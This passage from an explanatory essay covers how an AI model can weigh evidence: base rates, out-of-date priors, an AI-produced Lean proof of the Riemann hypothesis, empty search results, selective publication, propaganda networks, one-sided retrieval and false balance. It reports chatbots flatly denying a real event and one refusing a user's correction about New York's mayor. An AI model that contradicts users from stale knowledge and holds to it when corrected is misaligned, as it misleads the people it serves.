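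Repeating the experiments is a more direct check. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 psychology studies. Significant results appeared in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repeats, and the repeats' effects were about half as large on average. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 succeeded. In cancer biology, Timothy Errington and colleagues (2021) found that the typical effect was 85% smaller the second time.

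A failed repeat does not prove the original finding false, since the second study can also be wrong by chance or differ in some important detail. But these projects support the use of priors. Surprising results in psychology held up less often than unsurprising ones. Before Camerer's team had its results, other researchers bet on which experiments would succeed. They expected 63% to succeed, and 62% did. They were also good at picking out which ones. An assistant that reads about a single surprising study should therefore write "one study found" and look for a repeat before it states the finding as fact.

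### Whether the slogan protects orthodoxy

David Deming (2016) complains in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", so people can apply it to anything they find hard to believe. He would reserve the word for claims that a mass of observations contradicts, such as Hume's miracles. A claim would not count just because it is new or because most experts reject it.

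Bayes' rule removes the need for a special category, but people can still disagree about the prior. There was no obvious way to calculate one for continental drift, which Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912. Wegener pointed out that South America and Africa had matching rocks and fossils of the same freshwater reptile. Most geologists preferred to believe that land bridges had once joined the continents and later sunk. They had some good reasons to doubt drift. Wegener could not name a force strong enough to move a continent, and he thought Greenland was drifting by metres a year, when the true figure is a few centimetres. Most geologists accepted drift only in the 1960s, after surveys found magnetic stripes showing that the ocean floor was spreading.

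The doctors who doubted that bacteria cause stomach ulcers also had evidence. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer examined more than 1,000 stomach samples and found no bacteria, probably because the stain he used hardly shows them. Barry Marshall drank a culture of the suspected bacterium in 1984 and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer. Trials then showed that ulcers came back far less often after antibiotics, and in 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for patients with the infection.

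Defenders of Sagan's rule can reply that the evidence eventually persuaded experts in both cases. They can add that many other claims experts dismissed were wrong, such as the 1989 announcement of nuclear fusion at room temperature, and that people remember Wegener because he was right. These are reasonable grounds for doubting a claim, but weaker grounds for refusing to investigate it. For about a decade, many people with ulcers took drugs to reduce acid or had surgery when a course of antibiotics could have cured them. An assistant with a low prior can say that a claim is probably false and still describe the best evidence for it and the test that would settle it.

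### When the prior is out of date

Wegener's critics could have read the evidence they rejected, but an assistant can also be wrong because the evidence appeared after its training data ended.

US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied it and added that such claims probably came from misinformation. *Wired* called these answers expected behaviour, because a model has no information from after its training data ends, which for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) disagrees. When CJR's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to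 have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blames the automatic systems that control when a chatbot searches.

Some doubt was justified that day. *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, a fact-check by the European Broadcasting Union, found that many of the pictures being shared were forgeries, some made with Google's AI tools. An assistant could have rejected those pictures without denying the event.

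Chatbots have made the same mistake about predictable changes. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, describes how ChatGPT insisted on 22 April 2026 that Eric Adams was the mayor of New York. Zohran Mamdani had been in office since 1 January, and ChatGPT did not change its answer when the user pointed this out. This is only one user's account, but the mistake was avoidable even without news of the result. Data from 2024 was enough to predict that New York would elect a mayor in November 2025, so a model trained on it had little basis for confidence in April 2026 about who held the job.

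Telling a model today's date may not be enough. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured what year openly available models treat as the present, both by asking them and by checking whether "was" or "will" was more likely to follow the words "In 2025 there". When the instructions specified a new year, the models stated that year 94.6% of the time, but their tenses changed to match it only 1.7% of the time. The models were small, and choosing a tense is very different from judging the news. Still, the result suggests that a model can give the right date and otherwise respond as if it were earlier.

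An assistant also can't treat its official cutoff date as the exact limit of its knowledge. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's knowledge can extend a few months past that date.

Models can sometimes tell when they don't know enough to judge a claim. For *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers gave a model 800 false claims about eight events that it appeared to know nothing about. For some events, such as the Paris Olympics, the model reported having no reliable basis for judging 55 to 63% of the claims. For the 2024 meeting of the World Economic Forum, the figure was only 17%, because conspiracy theories about the Forum are much older than that meeting. The researchers relied on the model's own reports, but the difference makes sense, since nobody needs recent news to reject the claim that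 the Forum implants microchips in people.

### The Riemann hypothesis

An assistant's estimate of how often a kind of claim is true can also go out of date. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved it every year and almost all of them are wrong. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

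Hardly anyone had expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the forecasting site Metaculus was still predicting one around 2035. Claude had put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Its biggest mistake, which it later acknowledged, was to ignore the possibility that someone was asking because a proof had already been found. If people are 200 times as likely to ask such a question when there has just been a proof, odds of 1 to 1,999 become 200 to 1,999, or about 9%, which would have been ample reason to run a search.

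The quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson did much better. On the day of the announcement, he bet in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof would stand, and pointed out that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean proof, while several without one had failed. This record is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three of the 722 had since been retracted, none with Lean code. But even if the code made no difference, all three would come from the other 55% about one time in six (0.55³, or 17%).

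A better reason for confidence is that very few errors can survive a proper check in Lean. A false result could get through if the code proved a different theorem from the one announced, or if it exploited a bug. Aaronson notes that earlier bugs had let people prove that 0 = 1. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after the proof, ruled out both possibilities. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several independent programs then checked the proof itself. The communities declared full confidence in it, although no one had read the whole argument, which would run to about 60,000 pages if written out, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*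 (2026).

The old base rate still applied to traditional proofs. On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, written without AI. Readers using AI models found problems in it within about eight hours, as Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

### Changing the default when the base rate changes

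A new base rate can reverse a conclusion even if the evidence stays the same. Suppose a user reports that AI has proved a famous conjecture and gives enough detail for a likelihood ratio of 20. If 1 in 1,000 such reports used to be true, the claim would have had a 2% chance of being true, like the cold pill claim. If 9 in 10 are true now, the chance is 99.4%. With these illustrative figures, an assistant still using the old prior would dismiss a report that is almost certainly true.

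Even experts have trouble keeping up with progress in AI. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) is a guide to checking one's own papers with AI. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, introduced it by admitting that he probably would not have believed it in 2024.

An assistant should therefore base its prior on a narrow, recent group of claims. "Proofs of the Riemann hypothesis" was too broad, because it grouped an independently checked Lean proof with a century and a half of failed attempts. "AI results with Lean code" is also too broad. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof OpenAI released for a problem about fluid flow does not match the written one. In that case, the Lean check is little evidence for the written argument.

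Sometimes an assistant should instead trust a kind of evidence less than before. A photograph of a prisoner under armed guard used to be strong evidence of an arrest because it was hard to fake. The forged pictures of Maduro show why an assistant should now give such a photograph a likelihood ratio much closer to 1, unless it knows where the photograph came from.

### When to search before doubting

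An assistant can't search for everything. CJR points out that live searches use computing resources and make users wait. A search matters most when the assistant is about to contradict the user about something that may have changed since its training.

| Claim from a user | Could it have become true since training? | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| "This engine produces more energy than it uses." | No | Explain why it is false. |
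| "The World Economic Forum implants microchips in people." | Hardly | Correct it, and search if the user mentions a new report. |
| "Mamdani is the mayor of New York." | Yes, on a date known in advance | Search. |
| "The US has captured Venezuela's president." | Yes, without warning | Search before denying it. |
| "AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis." | Yes, and such claims are now true more often | Search, and find out who has checked the proof. |

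The answer should also reflect how much checking has been done. On 20 November, the assistant would have been right to say that a mathematician had announced a proof and others were examining it, much as Yates (2026) did in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. A day later, it could state that the hypothesis was proved.

An assistant without a search tool can tell the user when its information ends and that it cannot confirm anything later. "I have no record of this, but it may have happened since" would have been an accurate answer about Maduro. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence in the first minutes after an event than a day later.

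An assistant can search first and still doubt what it finds. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested popular chatbots with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than ordinary search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

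## Fifth step: correcting for unequal evidence

The evidence an assistant finds is rarely a fair sample of the evidence that exists. Researchers leave disappointing results unpublished, and a well-funded organisation can put one claim on hundreds of websites. An assistant that treats its search results as representative can be badly wrong even if its prior and standard of proof are sensible. It also has to decide what to conclude when it finds no evidence.

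### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a user says that a certain model of kettle caused a house fire last year, and the assistant finds no trace of one. Bayes' rule treats this result like any other piece of evidence:

**likelihood ratio = chance of finding nothing if the claim is true ÷ chance of finding nothing if it is false**

A thorough search might cover the official product safety register, the local newspapers and the manufacturer's notices, and miss a real fire 10% of the time. If there was no fire, it would find nothing 95% of the time and something misleading, such as a fire in a similar kettle, the other 5%. The ratio of the two chances of finding nothing is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11. For a shallow search that would miss 90% of real fires, the ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95.

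| Probability before the search | After a thorough search | After a shallow search |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 79% |
| 50% | 10% | 49% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 4.7% |

After a shallow search or a thorough one, the assistant could truthfully write "I found no record of a fire". But only the thorough search gives the user much reason to doubt the claim, so the assistant should say where it looked. Repeating the shallow search with slightly different words adds little, because it will probably miss the same pages again.

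The hard part is estimating how often a search would miss the truth. An assistant can consider whether anyone would have written about the event, in which language, and whether its search tool can read the pages where the account would appear. It can also test the search on a similar event that it knows happened, such as another kettle fire. If the search misses that event, the search is shallow.

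The user may reply that the company paid the family to keep quiet. The search is weak evidence against a secret fire, because a secret fire would leave nothing to find. But a secret fire is also much less likely to begin with. Suppose the assistant first gave a 49% chance to a publicly reported fire and 1% to a secret one. After the thorough search, the chance of a reported fire falls to about 9%, and the chance of a secret one rises only to about 2%.

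### Arguments from ignorance and the devil's proof

We can use the same ratio to judge when an argument from ignorance, such as "nobody has found a side effect", is sound. The claim being rejected must be one that would have left evidence if it were true, and somebody competent must have looked in the right places. For example, if a station's timetable lists no Sunday train to Vienna, a traveller can conclude that there isn't one, because the timetable is meant to be complete. A travel blog that mentions no such train is much weaker evidence.

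An assistant can sometimes calculate how much an absence rules out. Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug and none of them has a seizure. If the drug caused seizures in 1 in 1,000 people, the chance of seeing none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The trial is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but it can't rule out a rate of 1 in 20,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the highest plausible rate is about three divided by the number of people.

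Some negatives can be proved, although people often say that none can. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number, and anyone can check that there is no elephant in the kitchen. Negatives are hard to prove when they cover more cases than anyone can check, as in "no kettle of this model has ever caught fire". Some positive claims, such as "every kettle of this model has worked safely", are just as hard to prove for the same reason.

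Lawyers call a demand for impossible proof a *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof. The classic example is proving that you own land, since you would have to show that the seller owned it, that the previous seller owned it, and so on back to the first owner. Roman law avoided this by giving ownership to people who had held land in good faith for long enough. Lawyers now also use the term for a demand to prove that something never happened.

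No search could be thorough enough to prove that a politician has never taken a bribe. If a user demands that proof, an assistant can ask which payment they have in mind, because it can check a specific accusation. If the user has no specific accusation, the assistant can say that it knows of no evidence of bribery and that nobody could prove the general denial.

### When someone selects the evidence

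Missing evidence is more misleading when it all points the same way. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared medical journals with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration, which receives trial results whether or not anyone publishes them. The agency had judged 38 of 74 antidepressant trials positive, and researchers had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, they left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as if they had succeeded. A reader of the journals would have thought 94% of the trials were positive, but the agency's figure was 51%.

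Companies have also selected evidence deliberately. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how American tobacco companies responded to studies linking smoking to cancer. From the 1950s onwards, the companies funded their own research, much of it on other possible causes of disease, and used it to argue that the question was still open. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." Some of this research was excellent. The industry helped fund the work of Stanley Prusiner, who later won a Nobel Prize for discovering prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease.

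*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner, 2020) uses a mathematical model to show how a propagandist can mislead policymakers without lying. Scientists in the model compare a familiar treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that works slightly more often. They share their results with each other, and policymakers read some of them and update by Bayes' rule. A propagandist who wants the policymakers to prefer the old treatment either runs extra experiments and publishes only the results unfavourable to the new one, or passes on only the unfavourable results from independent scientists. In many runs, the scientists correctly concluded that the new treatment was better, while the policymakers became confident that it wasn't.

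Suppose the new treatment works 60% of the time, and a company runs 100 studies of 10 patients each. By chance, about 17 studies will find that it worked for fewer than half the patients. The company publishes only those 17. Suppose each of them had four successes, the most it could have had. A reader who took them at face value while deciding between a 60% success rate and a 50% one would still cut the odds of the 60% rate by a factor of more than 30,000.

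The company needs small studies to do this. If it had put the same 1,000 patients into 10 studies of 100, the chance of even one unfavourable result would be only about one in six. An assistant should therefore be more suspicious of many small studies with the same sponsor than of one large study.

Knowing how many studies the company ran would change the conclusion completely. If the new treatment were no better than the old one, about 38 of the 100 small studies should have come out unfavourable, so 17 is strong evidence that it is better. Many countries require researchers to register clinical trials before they start so that others can find out how many were run. An assistant that finds only favourable trials of a drug can check a register for others that finished years ago but whose results were never published.

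It is harder to say how far to discount a study because of who paid for it. The figures are unusually clear for reviews of passive smoking. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero found that 29 of 31 reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 10 of the 75 other reviews.

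Passive smoking does cause disease, so these figures show how often each group reached the wrong conclusion. Authors with industry links did so 94% of the time. Even if they always judged harmless things to be harmless, their finding of "harmless" would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.94, or 1.06, so it provides almost no evidence. The same finding from the other authors could have a ratio of up to 1/0.13, or about 7.5.

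Most funded research deserves a smaller discount than this. Drug companies pay for most trials of new medicines, so an assistant that dismissed every commercially sponsored study would ignore much of what doctors know about drugs. Regulators can demand the full data from these trials, which limits what the companies can hide. The discount should depend on whether the sponsor could choose which results people would see.

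### When many documents share one source

An assistant that searches the web may find ten articles that all support a claim. Suppose each article alone would have a likelihood ratio of 3, and the claim's prior was 1 in 1,000.

| Where the ten articles came from | Combined ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reporters who investigated separately | 59,049 | 98% |
| Two reporters, with eight copies of their articles | 9 | 0.9% |
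| One reporter, with nine copies | 3 | 0.3% |

Copies are slightly stronger evidence than this if the editors checked the story. Suppose each of the nine editors would independently have rejected it 10% of the time if it were false, and never if it were true. Each copy then has a ratio of 1/0.9, and all ten articles together have a ratio of about 7.7. The claim is still less than 1% likely to be true.

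An assistant should try to trace articles to their origins before counting them. Articles probably share a source if they contain the same quotation or unusual mistake, or link to the same press release.

Propagandists produce copies on purpose. According to NewsGuard findings cited by CEPA, a think tank, the pro-Kremlin Pravda network spread an average of 18,000 articles for each false claim across 150 websites in 46 languages. An assistant should treat all of those articles as roughly one unreliable source.

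### How chatbots handle propaganda and partisan news

Chatbots seem to handle this kind of propaganda fairly well. In the test by NPR and NewsGuard that Huo reports, researchers took 15 false stories that had spread since December 2025 and wrote a neutral question about each, plus one that assumed the story was true. One of the latter was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", when Russia had in fact shelled it. In July 2026 the researchers put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

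An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the beginning, analysed it correctly and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and only mentioned in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. A Google spokesperson objected that many of the answers marked as failures gave useful context and links.

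In August 2025, NewsGuard had found that chatbots gave wrong answers to 35% of its questions about false news stories. The two results don't establish a trend, because the tests used different stories and questions.

Partisan websites that resemble local newspapers are a different problem, because much of what they publish may be true. For an audit published in September 2026, NewsGuard asked seven chatbots about US elections, using prompts that involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named.

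The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok (7 of 24 answers) to 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 of 24). With so few answers from each chatbot, smaller differences may be due to chance. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the left-leaning networks had published far more. Because NewsGuard built the prompts around these sites, the audit does not show how often they appear in answers to ordinary questions. NewsGuard sells a browser extension that labels unreliable news sources, so it benefits when people worry about them.

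NPR found something similar a month later. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT used a network of such sites in its answers about races for the House of Representatives, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) adds that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those in the test, and that one site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the Democrat Sean McCann. When NPR asked which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed McCann first, for having the most detailed published plan, and cited the Beacon.

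That answer may well be accurate, but the amount of detail ChatGPT could find depended on who had paid for articles, much as it did for the policymakers in the propaganda model. ChatGPT could have pointed out that the site covers only one candidate, and then looked for the other candidates' plans on their own websites.

The two NPR tests measured different things, one whether chatbots reached the right conclusion and the other what they cited. Still, chatbots might do better with war propaganda because fact-checkers and major newspapers write about false war stories, while hardly anyone writes about a House candidate's plan for the cost of living. Huo mentions work by the researcher Morgan Wack that supports this explanation. In that work, AI tools were wrong more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

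### What one-sided search results do to an answer

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that isolates the effect of true but selectively chosen documents. The researchers wrote 210 questions on 42 controversial topics and had an assistant read the five most relevant documents from a large collection before answering each one. They then added documents that argued for only one side. Two people checked a sample of 252 of these documents and judged that every one made verifiable claims that its sources supported.

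Another AI model scored each answer +1 if it favoured the proposal in the question, −1 if it opposed the proposal, and 0 if it was neutral. An average of 0 means the answers lean neither way overall.

| Added documents, as a share of those arguing for or against | Average when they were in favour | Average when they were against |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
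| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

If no answers were neutral, a score of +0.373 would mean that 69% were in favour and 31% against. The added documents had so much influence partly because the search ranked them highly. At the highest share, they made up about a third of what the assistant read. Four other models, from different companies, also shifted towards whichever side had more documents.

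Yang and colleagues tested a two-part remedy. A small classifier labels each document as for, against or neutral, and the system passes the model two in favour, two against and one neutral. They also added a warning to the model that its material may be one-sided and an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides. At the highest share of added documents, the remedy changed the average from +0.373 to +0.024 in one direction and from −0.325 to +0.019 in the other.

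Most of the reduction came from the choice of documents. With the instruction alone, the averages only shrank to +0.256 and −0.291, since a model cannot weigh arguments it was not given. Choosing five documents with different content was less reliable than choosing by side, because five documents can contain five different arguments for the same conclusion.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, June 2026) also suggests that instructions achieve little. It breaks an answer into separate claims and checks each one against every document the assistant was given. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. One score is the share of claims in conflict. The other is the average share of relevant documents that contradict a claim, so a claim with three documents for it and one against gets 0.25. Low scores are better, because a claim that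 mentions the disagreement, such as "most people should get vaccinated, but some with severe allergies should not", counts as supported by both sides.

The method was about 93% accurate at detecting conflicts on a benchmark of 2,293 examples. Liu and colleagues then had three models write 100 short reports each from documents that disagreed. With no special instructions, 51% of the claims by GPT-5.4 Mini were in conflict. Detailed rules about hedging and naming sources reduced this only to 50%, and the same rules raised the figure for Qwen3 from 54% to 56%. The score may be part of the problem, because a report containing "A found a benefit" and "B found none" is balanced as a whole, but each half can count as a one-sided claim.

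Telling a model about the specific conflicts in its answer worked better than instructing it to pay attention to the evidence. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, one Gemini model's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% when it was shown the conflicts in its first answer and tried again, but only to 86.8% with the instruction. Across four models, feedback about conflicts corrected between 37% and 74% of the wrong answers in which a conflict had been found, and made fewer than 4% of the right answers wrong.

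### Whether balance creates a false tie

One of the spoiled answers was about whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. A model had correctly answered that only importing and selling it are, but it changed its mind after it learned that several documents said otherwise. The method gives every document equal weight, so a mistake that many websites repeat looks like strong evidence. It also takes only one contradicting document to put a claim in conflict. If an assistant finds 49 sources that say the earth is round and one that says it is flat, the first score treats the shape of the earth like any other disputed question. (The second score would at least be low, at 0.02.)

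The remedy by Yang and colleagues has a similar weakness. Suppose a search about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine returns 50 documents, of which 46 say that it does not cause autism, two say that it does, and two are neutral. If the top 20 contain fewer than two documents saying that it does, the system looks further down the list until it finds two. The model then receives two documents on each side and can detect that the evidence is lopsided only from what it learned in training.

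Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions without a widely accepted answer, for which an average near zero is a reasonable aim. Balancing did not seem to harm the answers when nobody had added one-sided documents. Ratings for covering the main arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, and ratings for accuracy hardly changed. But an assistant would first have to work out which questions are open, which the system does not do.

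Passing on whatever the search ranks highest is not neutral either. The top five documents about the vaccine might all say that it is safe but never mention the claim that worried the user, so they wouldn't help the assistant explain why that claim is wrong.

For a factual question, it seems better for the assistant to choose what to read separately from deciding how much weight to give each side. It can read the minority side's best document so that it can respond to it, but judge the balance from the whole body of evidence, after grouping copies together and discounting selectively reported results. A good systematic review has often done this already. Reading equal numbers of documents from each side makes more sense for a question about values, where the purpose is to understand each position and a count of documents shows only which side writes more.

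### Supplying the missing side on purpose

An assistant can also present both sides as a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the participant could question both. In another 448 sessions, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time.

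| Participants | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The debates raised accuracy in both groups by about seven percentage points. They also made participants with mainstream views less likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, which happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. Among sceptics, the difference in accuracy between debates and single advisers was small enough to be due to chance.

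A real assistant should be right much more than half the time, which changes the comparison between a single adviser and a debate. The detailed results show that participants reached the right answer in about 84% of sessions in which the single adviser argued for the truth, about 37% of those in which it argued for a falsehood, and 70% of debates. A single adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would therefore have left people better informed than a debate did. This estimate is rough, because an adviser that could choose its side might also argue differently, but it suggests that an assistant should answer directly when it has good grounds for confidence and stage a debate when it does not.

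*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether opposing roles help when a model, not a person, reaches the verdict. The study used 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, and every system received the same mix of relevant and irrelevant passages for each claim. The opposing roles are an Advocate, which quotes evidence for or against the claim, and a Challenger, which looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. An Auditor then judges what each quotation shows, without being told what it was quoted to show. A fixed rule converts the Auditor's findings into a verdict, or gives no verdict if no finding survives.

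| Method, using the same small model | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One reading | 186 |
| Majority of five readings | 196 |
| Roles alone | 164 |
| Roles, with the single reading wherever they reach no verdict | 195 |

Used alone, the roles did worst because they reached no verdict on almost half the claims. Combined with the single reading, they did about as well as asking the same model five times, and used a similar amount of computation. But they do leave a record of the quotations behind each verdict, which a person could check.

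The roles did not help with the 45 claims on which the evidence really did conflict. None of the six combinations of models got any of these right, while the single reading got seven. Under the rule, evidence counted as conflicting only if the Auditor accepted findings on both sides, which almost never happened. The choice of Auditor mattered much more than the choice of Advocate and Challenger. Two combinations with the same Auditor reached the same outcome on 85 to 95% of the claims.

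In another test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant passages and left only those about other claims. The roles still reached a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims, and the single reading reached one on 43. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The Advocate and the Challenger both quoted a passage about a prank website called React 365 as evidence against the claim, and the Auditor agreed.

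A challenger that reads the same documents as everyone else can't supply evidence that the search missed. To find the other side of an argument, an assistant may have to run a second search, worded the way an opponent would word it. This may not improve accuracy. In an earlier trial by the same team, a small model that searched once more before giving a second verdict still got 50 out of 100 answers right.

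## Sixth step: writing the answer without false balance

An assistant can weigh the evidence correctly and still mislead the user in writing the answer. Suppose 97 of 100 specialists hold one view. If the assistant quotes one specialist from each side, many readers will think the field is split. If it writes only that "scientists agree", they won't learn that anyone objects, or why. Journalists have made both mistakes, and experiments on readers give some idea of how much harm false balance does and what reduces it.

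### Why journalists adopted balance

Newspapers adopted balance partly to set themselves apart from the partisan press and partly because it saves work. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, quote earlier researchers who called balance "a surrogate for validity checks", since a typical reporter has neither the time nor the expertise to check a scientific claim. A reporter who cannot tell which of two scientists is right can at least quote both accurately.

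To find out how often newspapers treated climate change this way, Boykoff and Boykoff searched four leading US papers, including the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, for news articles about global warming published from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543 and read a random sample of 636, of which 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming.

| How the article treated the cause of warming | Share of the 340 articles |
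|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human causes and to purely natural ones | 53% |
| Both views, with more emphasis on human causes | 35% |
| Both views, with more emphasis on doubts about human causes | 6% |
| Human causes only | 6% |

Boykoff and Boykoff thought the articles in the second row came closest to the science. The newspapers' coverage did not differ significantly from the scientists' view in 1988 and 1989, but it did in every year from 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report.

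The study also counted how often the newspapers gave equal attention to mandatory and voluntary action on emissions, and treated that as a departure from the scientific consensus too. The blog Inkstain (2008) accepted that coverage of the science had a problem, but objected that the study confused scientific findings with what governments should do. The objection is fair, because a newspaper that gives equal space to a carbon tax and to voluntary cuts has not misreported any climate science. The 53% figure for human causes is therefore more useful.

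The figure is also old. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of the 2,662 articles on the causes of climate change, 90% presented humans as the main cause, 6% gave natural causes equal weight, and 4% denied or played down the human role. The two studies covered different sets of newspapers, and the later one included letters and editorials. But both covered the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and in the later study only 7% and 4% of their articles, respectively, gave the two explanations equal weight.

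Accuracy varied widely around this average. Canada's *National Post* was accurate in 71% of its articles and the *Toronto Star* in 97%. Accuracy across all the newspapers fell to 82% in 2010, after hackers published emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and reached 96% in 2015. McAllister and colleagues cite other researchers who found that journalists had begun to quote contrarians mainly to dismiss them.

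Researchers had cited the 2004 study 808 times since 2016, often as evidence that the problem continues. An assistant that learned about the press from those citations might describe newspapers as they were 20 years ago.

### What the BBC changed

In 2010 the BBC Trust, which then oversaw the BBC, asked the geneticist Steve Jones to examine the broadcaster's science programmes. In the Trust's *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011), Jones praised most of them but thought that producers sometimes applied the impartiality rules too rigidly, for example on vaccine safety, genetically modified crops and climate change. When an inquiry found no reason to doubt the honesty of climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, the programme *Newsnight* let a prominent climate change denier speak first, last and longest.

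The Trust concluded that programmes should give views "due weight" and make clear to the audience what is well-established fact and what is opinion. It did not want to exclude critics, and it accepted that experts are sometimes wrong. Researchers at Imperial College London, who analysed the programmes for the review, found that contributors expressed caution about scientific claims in only a minority of the coverage, and that about three-quarters of the broadcast news items on research covered work that an institution had promoted with a press release. The BBC was too generous to critics on a few famous topics, but it was perhaps also too trusting of new findings on many others.

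In 2014 Jones complained that BBC News was still making the same mistakes (Ponsford, 2014, *'BBC News sticking two fingers up to management' says prof*). In 2017 a radio interviewer failed to challenge false climate claims by Lord Lawson, a former finance minister, and the broadcasting regulator later ruled that the BBC had broken its rules.

In September 2018, the BBC sent its journalists new guidance, which Hickman obtained (*BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*, 2018). Under this guidance, journalists do not need a denier to balance a report on climate change, just as they would not invite someone to deny that Manchester United won 2-0 last Saturday. A denier may still appear occasionally if the interviewer knows enough to challenge them. Sceptics belong in debates about how fast the climate will change and what governments should do, and the audience should know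 which organisation they represent.

The guidance also distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. "Climate change makes this kind of event more frequent" often has good evidence behind it, but "climate change caused this event" needs evidence about that particular flood or heatwave. Ed Hawkins, a climate scientist whom Hickman consulted, welcomed the guidance but thought it could be more explicit about what counts as false balance.

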